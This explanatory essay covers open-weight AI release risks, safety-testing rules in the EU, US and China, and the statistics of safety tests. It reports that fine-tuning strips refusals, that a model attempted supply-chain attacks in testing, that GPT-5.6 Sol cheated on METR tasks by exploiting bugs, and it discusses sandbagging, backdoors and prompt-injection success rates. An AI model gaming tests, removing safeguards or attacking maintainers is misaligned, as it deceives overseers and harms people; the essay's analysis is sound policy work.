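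Releasing weights also gives more people control over what a model does. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do, but other people can adapt an open model to a neglected language or a specialised job without paying to train one from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 prices, and leading models now cost far more.

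Releasing weights spreads control over how people use models much more than control over who makes them. A company that downloads a model still depends on whoever can afford to train the next one, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that release will reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power. Products that use the same few open models also share the same flaws, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint proposal by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. A licence can also leave the developer some control. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that institutions with more than $10 billion in annual revenue need a security review before they can offer GLM-5.3 as a service to others.

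### The case against release

The main argument against release is that nobody can undo it, while a developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later. Hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has downloaded it can pass it on. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved users in 2023, but copies soon spread through file-sharing networks.

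While a developer waits to release a model's weights, researchers and defenders go without the model. Closed weights also may not stay closed, since someone could steal them, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. But the developer can end a delay at any time and can't undo a release, which is a good reason to wait when it doesn't yet know how dangerous the model is and expects to find out soon. This is a weaker reason when equally capable models are already public.

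Opponents also argue that people can remove a published model's safeguards. When OpenAI retrained its own gpt-oss model to stop refusing, refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero with little loss of ability. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless material had this effect.

Closed models' safeguards also fail, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming, without testing its defences, that a closed release is safer. Altering the largest open models also takes expertise and a lot of computing power, but one skilled team can share an altered copy with thousands of people who could not have made it themselves. When a closed model's safeguards fail, the developer can repair them or close the offender's account.

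The remaining objection is that the developer can no longer monitor use. A company that runs a closed model sees every request and may notice somebody preparing an attack. When people run downloaded weights on their own machines, the privacy that protects a hospital's records also hides a criminal's plans from the developer. The developer also can't make users label the output as AI-generated.

Monitoring has limits because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a thief or from the engineer who will fix it. Companies that host open models can also watch for abuse on their own servers, but this mostly catches careless attackers, since careful ones would avoid those servers.

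### Marginal risk

Both sides can point to real benefits and harms, so it helps to ask what a release would change. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk society faces because of open models, compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

A model that repeats facts about a pathogen from Wikipedia adds little risk, however alarming the answer looks. To estimate the difference, an analyst should:

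1. name the threat and the likely attackers;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six didn't show that open models increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

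They then assessed two cases as of February 2024. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because people can adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop, and several incidents had already occurred. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools, nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open models for this, and defenders could use the same models. The second finding assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

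Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and each new open model adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from those already public. Each release looks minor, but ten of them double the chance to 2%. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation. Comparing each release with what was available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the latest rival, would reveal it. Marginal risk also leaves out the benefits of release and any dangers that nobody has thought of.

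The most important factor is how capable the model is. If a model is too weak to help with serious harm, removing its safeguards changes little, and the benefits of release can easily outweigh the risk. A model that only matches those already public may be dangerous, but publishing it adds little danger. The decision is hardest when a model could help cause mass harm and is better at it than anything people can already download.

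Tse and colleagues would set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, though they give no figure for how much lower. They would judge each model by the most a well-resourced team could get out of it. Releases that surpass the best closed models would need the most testing, and those well behind would need much less. Z.ai's support for a stricter threshold is notable because the company has a commercial interest in publishing models.

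### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Developers had usually tested how often such models refused harmful requests, which is of little use for judging a model that others can retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead made a version of gpt-oss-120b that was as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

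OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its own closed model, o3, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Overall, the altered model did worse than o3, which was below the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the biological abilities already available in open models.

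Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the rival open models the same extra training. That training would probably have raised the rivals' scores and reduced any lead that gpt-oss had, so its omission doesn't weaken the claim that gpt-oss added little. It does suggest that the models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores indicated.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was measuring the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, and both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. The marginal risk therefore fell during the measurement, although the model's abilities had not changed.

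METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the methods before release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. OpenAI chose the reviewers and made the final decision, but anyone who doubts the result can now run a similar test on the published weights. A later test might give a worse result, because attackers can apply better training methods and tools to the same weights for years.

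### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since people can remove a safeguard added after training, a developer might do better to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total, while a milder one used a classifier to restore some harmless ones during the last part of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

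The models trained on filtered data scored poorly on questions about weapons-related biology but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best defences added after training.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every kind of attack. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and the tests measured knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

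OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved several sets of biology text in the training data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Half the material may be enough to learn from. Filtering is also likely to suit biology better than hacking. Most users don't need an assistant with detailed knowledge of pathogens, but a model that has never learned about security flaws would be bad at fixing them. Much of the skill of hacking also comes from ordinary programming.

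### GLM-5.3 and the gap with closed models

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, according to Cornelißen, the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It published them on 28 August, later than the date it had announced, after what IT之家 describes as two extra weeks of safety assessment. Z.ai reports that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. It scored slightly higher than two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding flaws, but lower than both at exploiting them.

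*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic also found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while leaving most of its normal abilities intact. Anthropic sells access to closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous, but others can check its results for GLM-5.3 on the published weights.

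If these results hold up, GLM-5.3 made few attacks possible that a closed model could not already carry out, but it gave access to people whom a closed developer would turn away or might catch. Defenders gained the same access and can use the model to search their own code. Even so, the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 is no longer a safe guide, because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

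Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what they cover. According to Bengio and colleagues, the research organisation Epoch AI combined 39 benchmarks into one score and, in 2025, put the best open models about a year behind. CAISI tested individual models in 2026 and found shorter gaps, of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. Both organisations' estimates are averages over many skills, and the gap in one dangerous skill may be smaller. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute examined the gap in hacking alone. Its comparison doesn't include GLM-5.3, whose weights came out about six weeks later.

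The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time. If a closed model breaks a popular browser in January, a six-month lag gives the browser's makers until July to fix the flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. A shorter lag leaves less time for repairs and for the open model's developer to learn from what happened with the closed one.

### Delayed and restricted release

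Developers can also publish later, publish less or choose who gets the weights. Each option keeps some benefits of openness and gives up others.

| Option | Examination by anyone | A version users can keep | Control in more hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Yes, but possibly after months of use | Yes, after the delay | Yes, with older technology |
| Smaller model only | Only of the smaller model | Yes, and on cheaper hardware | Partly, since the best model stays with the developer |
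| Older checkpoints only | Of earlier training, but not the model in use | Yes, with weaker abilities | Partly |
| Checkpoints for vetted researchers | No | No | No |

A delay helps only if somebody uses the time and the developer is prepared to cancel the release. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access through its own service, and it released the weights last. Two extra weeks is shorter than the 20 business days that an independent evaluation often needs, according to the AEF-1 standard. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release altogether if the model crossed a "red line", such as a specified level of danger in biology or hacking.

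Publishing a smaller model keeps most of the benefits of open weights for people who want a private, stable tool. It helps outsiders scrutinise the large model much less, because the two may behave differently. A developer could slant its large assistant towards its own products and leave the slant out of the small one. Older checkpoints of the large model help more, because outsiders can compare the current service with a checkpoint from before the slant appeared.

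Releasing checkpoints only to vetted researchers lets them study the most capable models closely with less risk of misuse. But if the developer does the vetting, it again chooses who can scrutinize its models. Copies can also leak, as LLaMA's did, and a leak becomes more likely as more researchers hold copies. Embedded evaluators avoid this risk because the weights never leave the developer's premises.

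A developer may one day be able to publish most of a model and withhold the dangerous part. Tse and colleagues describe early work that confines selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that the developer can leave those modules out of the release. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Policy in the United States, the European Union and China

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged American developers to release open models.

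The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its duties, but the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", don't get the full exemption. Tse and colleagues report that under the Act's code of practice, their providers are still expected to evaluate the models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Anyone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its abilities or risks can become its provider and take on the same duties.

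China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and state which uses they prohibit. The guidance covers how to release weights and does not ban their release.

National rules have limited effect, because people anywhere can download weights published in another country. A government that stopped its own developers from publishing would reduce the danger only where their models were more capable than those already available from abroad. Either way, it would lose the benefits of having outsiders examine its developers' models.

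## What existing safety-testing rules require

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model, but nobody has to. A safety-testing standard makes somebody responsible for testing a model, open or closed, usually before the public can use it. A complete standard has five parts:

1. which models it covers;
2. what the tester looks for;
3. how the tester looks for it;
4. who does the testing;
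5. what result the model needs, and what happens if it falls short.

Suppose a law requires a government laboratory to ask every model above a certain size 500 questions about biological weapons, and bans the release of any model that gives useful answers to more than 25. This law has all five parts. Without the last part, the ban, the laboratory could run the same test, but the developer could release a model even if it gave useful answers to all 500 questions.

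A benchmark such as ExploitBench supplies only the second and third parts. It provides tasks and a scoring method, but somebody else has to decide which models to test and what score is good enough. A company's own safety framework may contain all five parts, but the company can rewrite it. A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish what it found, and publishing a terrible result fulfils it. A government can make passing a test one condition of a licence, which is official permission to release a product or run a business, but it can also grant licences without any test.

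Most of the rules for leading models lack the fifth part or leave it to the developer.

| Rule | Models covered | Tested for | How | Who tests | Result and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, other large-scale risks | State-of-the-art methods that the developer chooses | Developer, plus outsiders with two exceptions | No release unless the risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria |
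| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier models; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks | As the developer's framework describes | Developer; outsiders optional | No set result; developer publishes a summary |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much as in California | Catastrophic risks | As the developer's framework describes | Developer; no audit required | No set result |
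| CAISI and UK AISI | Models that developers agree to submit | Mainly national security risks | The institutes' own tests | Government | No set result |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold | Advanced hacking ability | Classified benchmarks | Government | No set result; early government access if the developer agrees |
| China's generative AI standard | Services for the public in mainland China | 31 kinds of unacceptable content | Question banks of a minimum size | Provider or a firm it hires | Numerical pass marks; report goes to the regulator |

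### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to fulfilling those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

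The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. In an accompanying statement, they warn that hundreds of models may cross the threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to narrow the group. Otherwise, duties designed for the most capable models would soon apply to ordinary ones.

A developer that follows the Code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; people losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks from its model. The Code doesn't prescribe particular tests, but it requires methods that are at least state of the art. Testers must be as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model,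 guard against sandbagging, and test the model with the tools the developer plans to give it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio got with OpenAI's Astra.

Besides running its own tests, the developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as an earlier one. Suppose a company has put its flagship through the full assessment and now plans a cheaper version. It can skip the outside evaluation for hacking if the cheaper version scores no higher than the flagship on tests of general ability and of hacking, and the company knows of no other reason to think it more dangerous. The earlier model can also be one that was on the market before the Code came out, even if no outsider ever tested it, unless there is reason to think its risks unacceptable.

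The second exception applies if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find one. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This exception closely resembles a proposal by interface, a Berlin think tank, to require outside assessment unless a four-week search found nobody. The think tank also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators, whereas the Code lists qualifications and leaves the developer to find someone who has them. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the outside evaluation requirement remained in the Code despite earlier discussions about removing it.

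The Code comes close to requiring a result, but it lets the developer decide what risks are acceptable. A developer may release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until further safeguards and a new assessment bring the risk down. The developer defines measurable tiers of risk for each danger, justifies them, and adds a safety margin for errors such as tests that missed an ability. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code yet disagree about whether good filters make it acceptable to release a model that can help a biology graduate make a known pathogen. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had told stakeholders not to expect key performance indicators in the final version.

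The AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, can at least examine the developer's reasoning. Before release, the developer must send it a report that includes the system prompt and explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that conclusion and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. The office needs staff who understand the report well enough to object, and the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people.

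Testing continues after release. The developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow its disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The developer selects the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

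### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a report before it offers such a model, or a substantially modified one, to others. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that every developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role third parties played.

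The reporting duty covers third-party evaluators "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a company could meet it by reporting that it found a serious risk and used no outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish and follow their own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. If the framework rules out releasing a model with certain abilities, releasing one could break the law, but the state has much less to enforce if the framework is vague.

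California's SB 53 also covers models the public can't use. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a company's safety framework must explain how it governs its internal use of frontier models, and the company must regularly submit summaries of its internal assessments of catastrophic risk. Officials who read these documents might learn of a risky internal model that an audit of its flagship model would miss.

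Anyone can read the report published in California, while the EU's AI Office receives a fuller account that the public may never see.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Earlier drafts required a third-party audit, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

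New York kept a few provisions of its own, requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and large ones to help pay for oversight. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. In both states, though, developers set the thresholds for catastrophic risk in their own frameworks. Illinois will add auditors in 2028 to check whether developers follow such frameworks, but it sets no pass mark for models either.

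Federal law may yet override some of these state rules. As of June 2026, a bipartisan discussion draft would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

### Government testing by agreement

The American and British testing institutes have the expertise to run demanding tests but no legal power to require them. CAISI, the American institute, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration began this testing and the Trump administration has continued it.

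The experts behind the EU's Code cite the UK AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment. They note that it attracted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind through fast hiring and pay that was unusually high for government, even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The lack of regulation may help, since a developer has less reason to hide a weakness from a tester that can't stop the release. But it also lets the developer limit what the institute tests, or release the model despite a bad result.

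In June 2026 President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model exceeds that threshold, after consulting other officials.

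A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The partners then get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. Cooperation is voluntary even for models that cross the threshold, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

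Keeping the benchmarks classified prevents developers from training a model on the questions, and it avoids publishing a detailed test of hacking skill that attackers could learn from. But outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, and they may not know which models crossed it. The benchmarks also measure only hacking skill, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

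The length of early access was disputed. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* cites a Politico report that the White House withdrew that draft after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a notable turn towards pre-release testing by an administration that had mainly promoted deregulation and exports.

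### China's pass marks

China has a safety test with numerical criteria. The binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures, which govern generative AI services for the public. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that supporting documents supply the practical detail. One is TC260-003, a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)). A national standard with largely the same tests, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025)).

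The standard applies to services regardless of model size and is aimed mainly at those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must build three question banks, update them at least monthly, and test their models on random samples from each. They must also check the training data.

| Test | Size of bank | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
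| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data | All the data | At least 4,000 items for people to check and 10% of the data for software | At least 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

The first bank must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. Because each provider writes its own questions, two services may get the same score on tests of very different difficulty.

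The Chinese test's 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any filter removes or changes it, so a provider can't reach it by adding a strict filter to a bad model. In this respect the test examines the model more than the deployed system, although the standard also requires providers to monitor what users type.

Under TC260-003, the provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and it submits the report when it files the service with the authorities. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal aspects must all sign. One person may sign in two of these roles. A company that builds its service on someone else's model must use one that has already completed the filing process.

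A low score doesn't automatically keep a service off the market. Under TC260-003, the provider marks each provision as met, unmet or not applicable. If its measures fell short, it describes them and its plan to improve, and the overall conclusion becomes "partially met". The document doesn't specify what the authorities must then do. The 2025 standard is also formally only "recommended", according to a catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025). The standard's main text includes the 90% mark, while the two refusal rates appear in an appendix of reference methods. The filing process still gives a provider a strong reason to meet all three thresholds if it needs the authorities to accept its filing.

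### What the Chinese test measures and leaves out

The first 8 of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading false and harmful information. Another 9 concern discrimination, 5 concern commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and 7 concern people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last 2, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical advice.

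The test therefore mixes political censorship with protections that many countries would recognise. A provider could mark an answer as a failure for insulting disabled people or for accurately describing something that embarrasses the government, and both would lower the same score. Readers who see only a score of 92% can't tell which kind of answer made up the other 8%.

A model can't pass by refusing every political question, because the bank of questions it should answer must include at least 20 on each of several Chinese subjects, including the country's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. Under TC260-003, providers should also guide their models towards "positive" content. Critical answers may fail a different test, so the safest course is to train models to give approved answers. This fits Ozerov's finding that recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed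 official positions, though it doesn't prove that the standard caused this behaviour.

Neither document contains a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. TC260-003 tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test questions or pass mark for these risks. The 2025 standard requires providers to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The auditing games suggest that such inspections could easily miss a backdoor.

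Unusually, the Chinese standard has a category that might cover the assistant that slants one relevant answer in a thousand towards its developer, because the commercial risks include using algorithms for unfair competition. But the question bank needs only 20 questions on that subject, so a random half of the minimum bank would contain about 10. The chance of at least one slanted answer among those 10 is about 1%, and a model that gave one could still score 99.9%.

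China's rules cover what a service tells the public, while the EU's Code concentrates on rarer and more severe harms. Numerical limits are easier to set for a service's answers, because a person can read 1,000 of them and count the ones that break a rule. For the harms in the EU's Code, there is no agreed way to convert a result such as a model's score on biology questions into the chance of an attack.

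### Who writes the technical standards

A committee of engineers, researchers and officials usually drafts a technical standard, revises it after comments and publishes it. Companies can normally ignore the standard until a law, a regulator or a large customer starts to rely on it. When a law relies on a standard, the committee has a good deal of influence over what the law requires, even though it did not enact the law.

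China's national standard took about two years to develop. TC260 released a preliminary draft in October 2023, the technical document in February 2024 and a draft of the national standard in May 2024. The final standard names 41 drafting organisations. More than half are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek, which have to meet the standard themselves. The others are mostly universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and none of the 41 is a consumer or civil-liberties group.

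Companies have good reasons to help set safety tests, since they know which tests are practical and employ many of the experts. They also have a reason to prefer tests they can already pass. In a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, CSET doubts whether China can enforce the stricter measures, given the AI industry's fierce competition and rapid pace.

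The EU had independent experts write its Code over nine months, in several drafts, with comments from developers, civil society and researchers. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers and national governments also had dedicated workshops, and the chairs planned more for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. The AI Act lets developers rely on the Code until a formal European standard covers the same duties. The experts hope the Code will be a starting point for global standards and want the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years. The Code already details how to run a good evaluation, including the testers' qualifications and the access they need, but it doesn't yet set a score to test against.

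The United States has less to build on. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, but no accepted standard defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The benchmarks under the June order are classified and cover only hacking. The AEF-1 standard is voluntary and concerns how evaluators work. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard for AI governance, but such a law could replace the states' separate disclosure rules without containing a test.

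## What a passed safety test shows

China's standard lets a service pass even if up to 10% of its answers fail. A stricter rule could allow no failures, but a model that fails rarely enough could still pass by luck. It could also pass because the tester asked the wrong questions, didn't try hard enough or marked the answers badly, or because it recognised the test.

### How many clean tests it takes

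If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its answers, a tester who checks *n* independent answers has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing no failure. For an assistant that slants one relevant answer in a thousand towards its developer, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 relevant answers and 5% after 3,000.

The tester doesn't normally know *p* and has to work backwards from the clean result. The tester usually finds the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

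After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A service that gives a billion answers could still produce about 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The tester would need 3 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a million answers.

The calculation assumes that graders recognise every failure. If they notice only a share *s*, the bound rises to 3/(*ns*). Slanted answers are easy to miss. If graders catch one in five, the bound after 10,000 clean tests is 0.15%, which is too high to rule out the slanted assistant.

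OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, give an idea of real failure rates. The company ran Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, through simulations of its own staff's coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. At those rates, a test of only 1,000 tasks would have had a 53% chance of producing no such flags for Astra and a 26% chance for Sol.

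### Test questions and real questions

The 3/*n* bound applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose a model fails in 1% of its answers about lawsuits and never fails on anything else. If 10% of users' questions concern lawsuits, it fails once in 1,000 answers to users. If only one test question in 1,000 concerns a lawsuit, it fails once in 100,000 test answers, and a test of 10,000 questions has a 90% chance of finding no failures. The tester would then report an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate of 0.1%.

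Rewording the same test questions may add little evidence, because a model that handles one version of a question well will probably handle the others well too. A test with 10,000 versions of 100 questions may be worth little more than a test with just the 100 questions.

Some tests make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI builds one set of tests from conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The company later added to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure we can learn much from results beyond a test's specific settings.

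Average failure rates are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for the inputs that work. In one automated test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in material it read. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better. For this reason, another of OpenAI's tests counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

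### Too little effort to find an ability

A model passes a test for a dangerous ability by scoring low. A developer that wants to release the model therefore has little reason to help it score high, and a low score may reflect too little effort at elicitation, the testers' term for bringing out the most a model can do.

Much of this effort now goes into the harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside testers, reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when the harness preserved important information from earlier steps. A tester with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

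Test results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process and write. The guidance cites an experiment in which UK AISI raised this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, so even that limit was too low to show the most the models could do. UK AISI has since reported that raising such limits also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

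A model can be unsafe even if attempts to misuse it rarely succeed. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 50 succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

Refusals can also lower a score, so OpenAI gave outside testers GPT-5 both with and without safety measures for their work on biology and hacking, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The version without safety measures is the better guide to the model's abilities, but users get the one with them, so a complete assessment needs both.

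### Eleven hours or more than 270

The result of even a thorough test can depend on how the tester scores it. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task prohibited. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

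| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |
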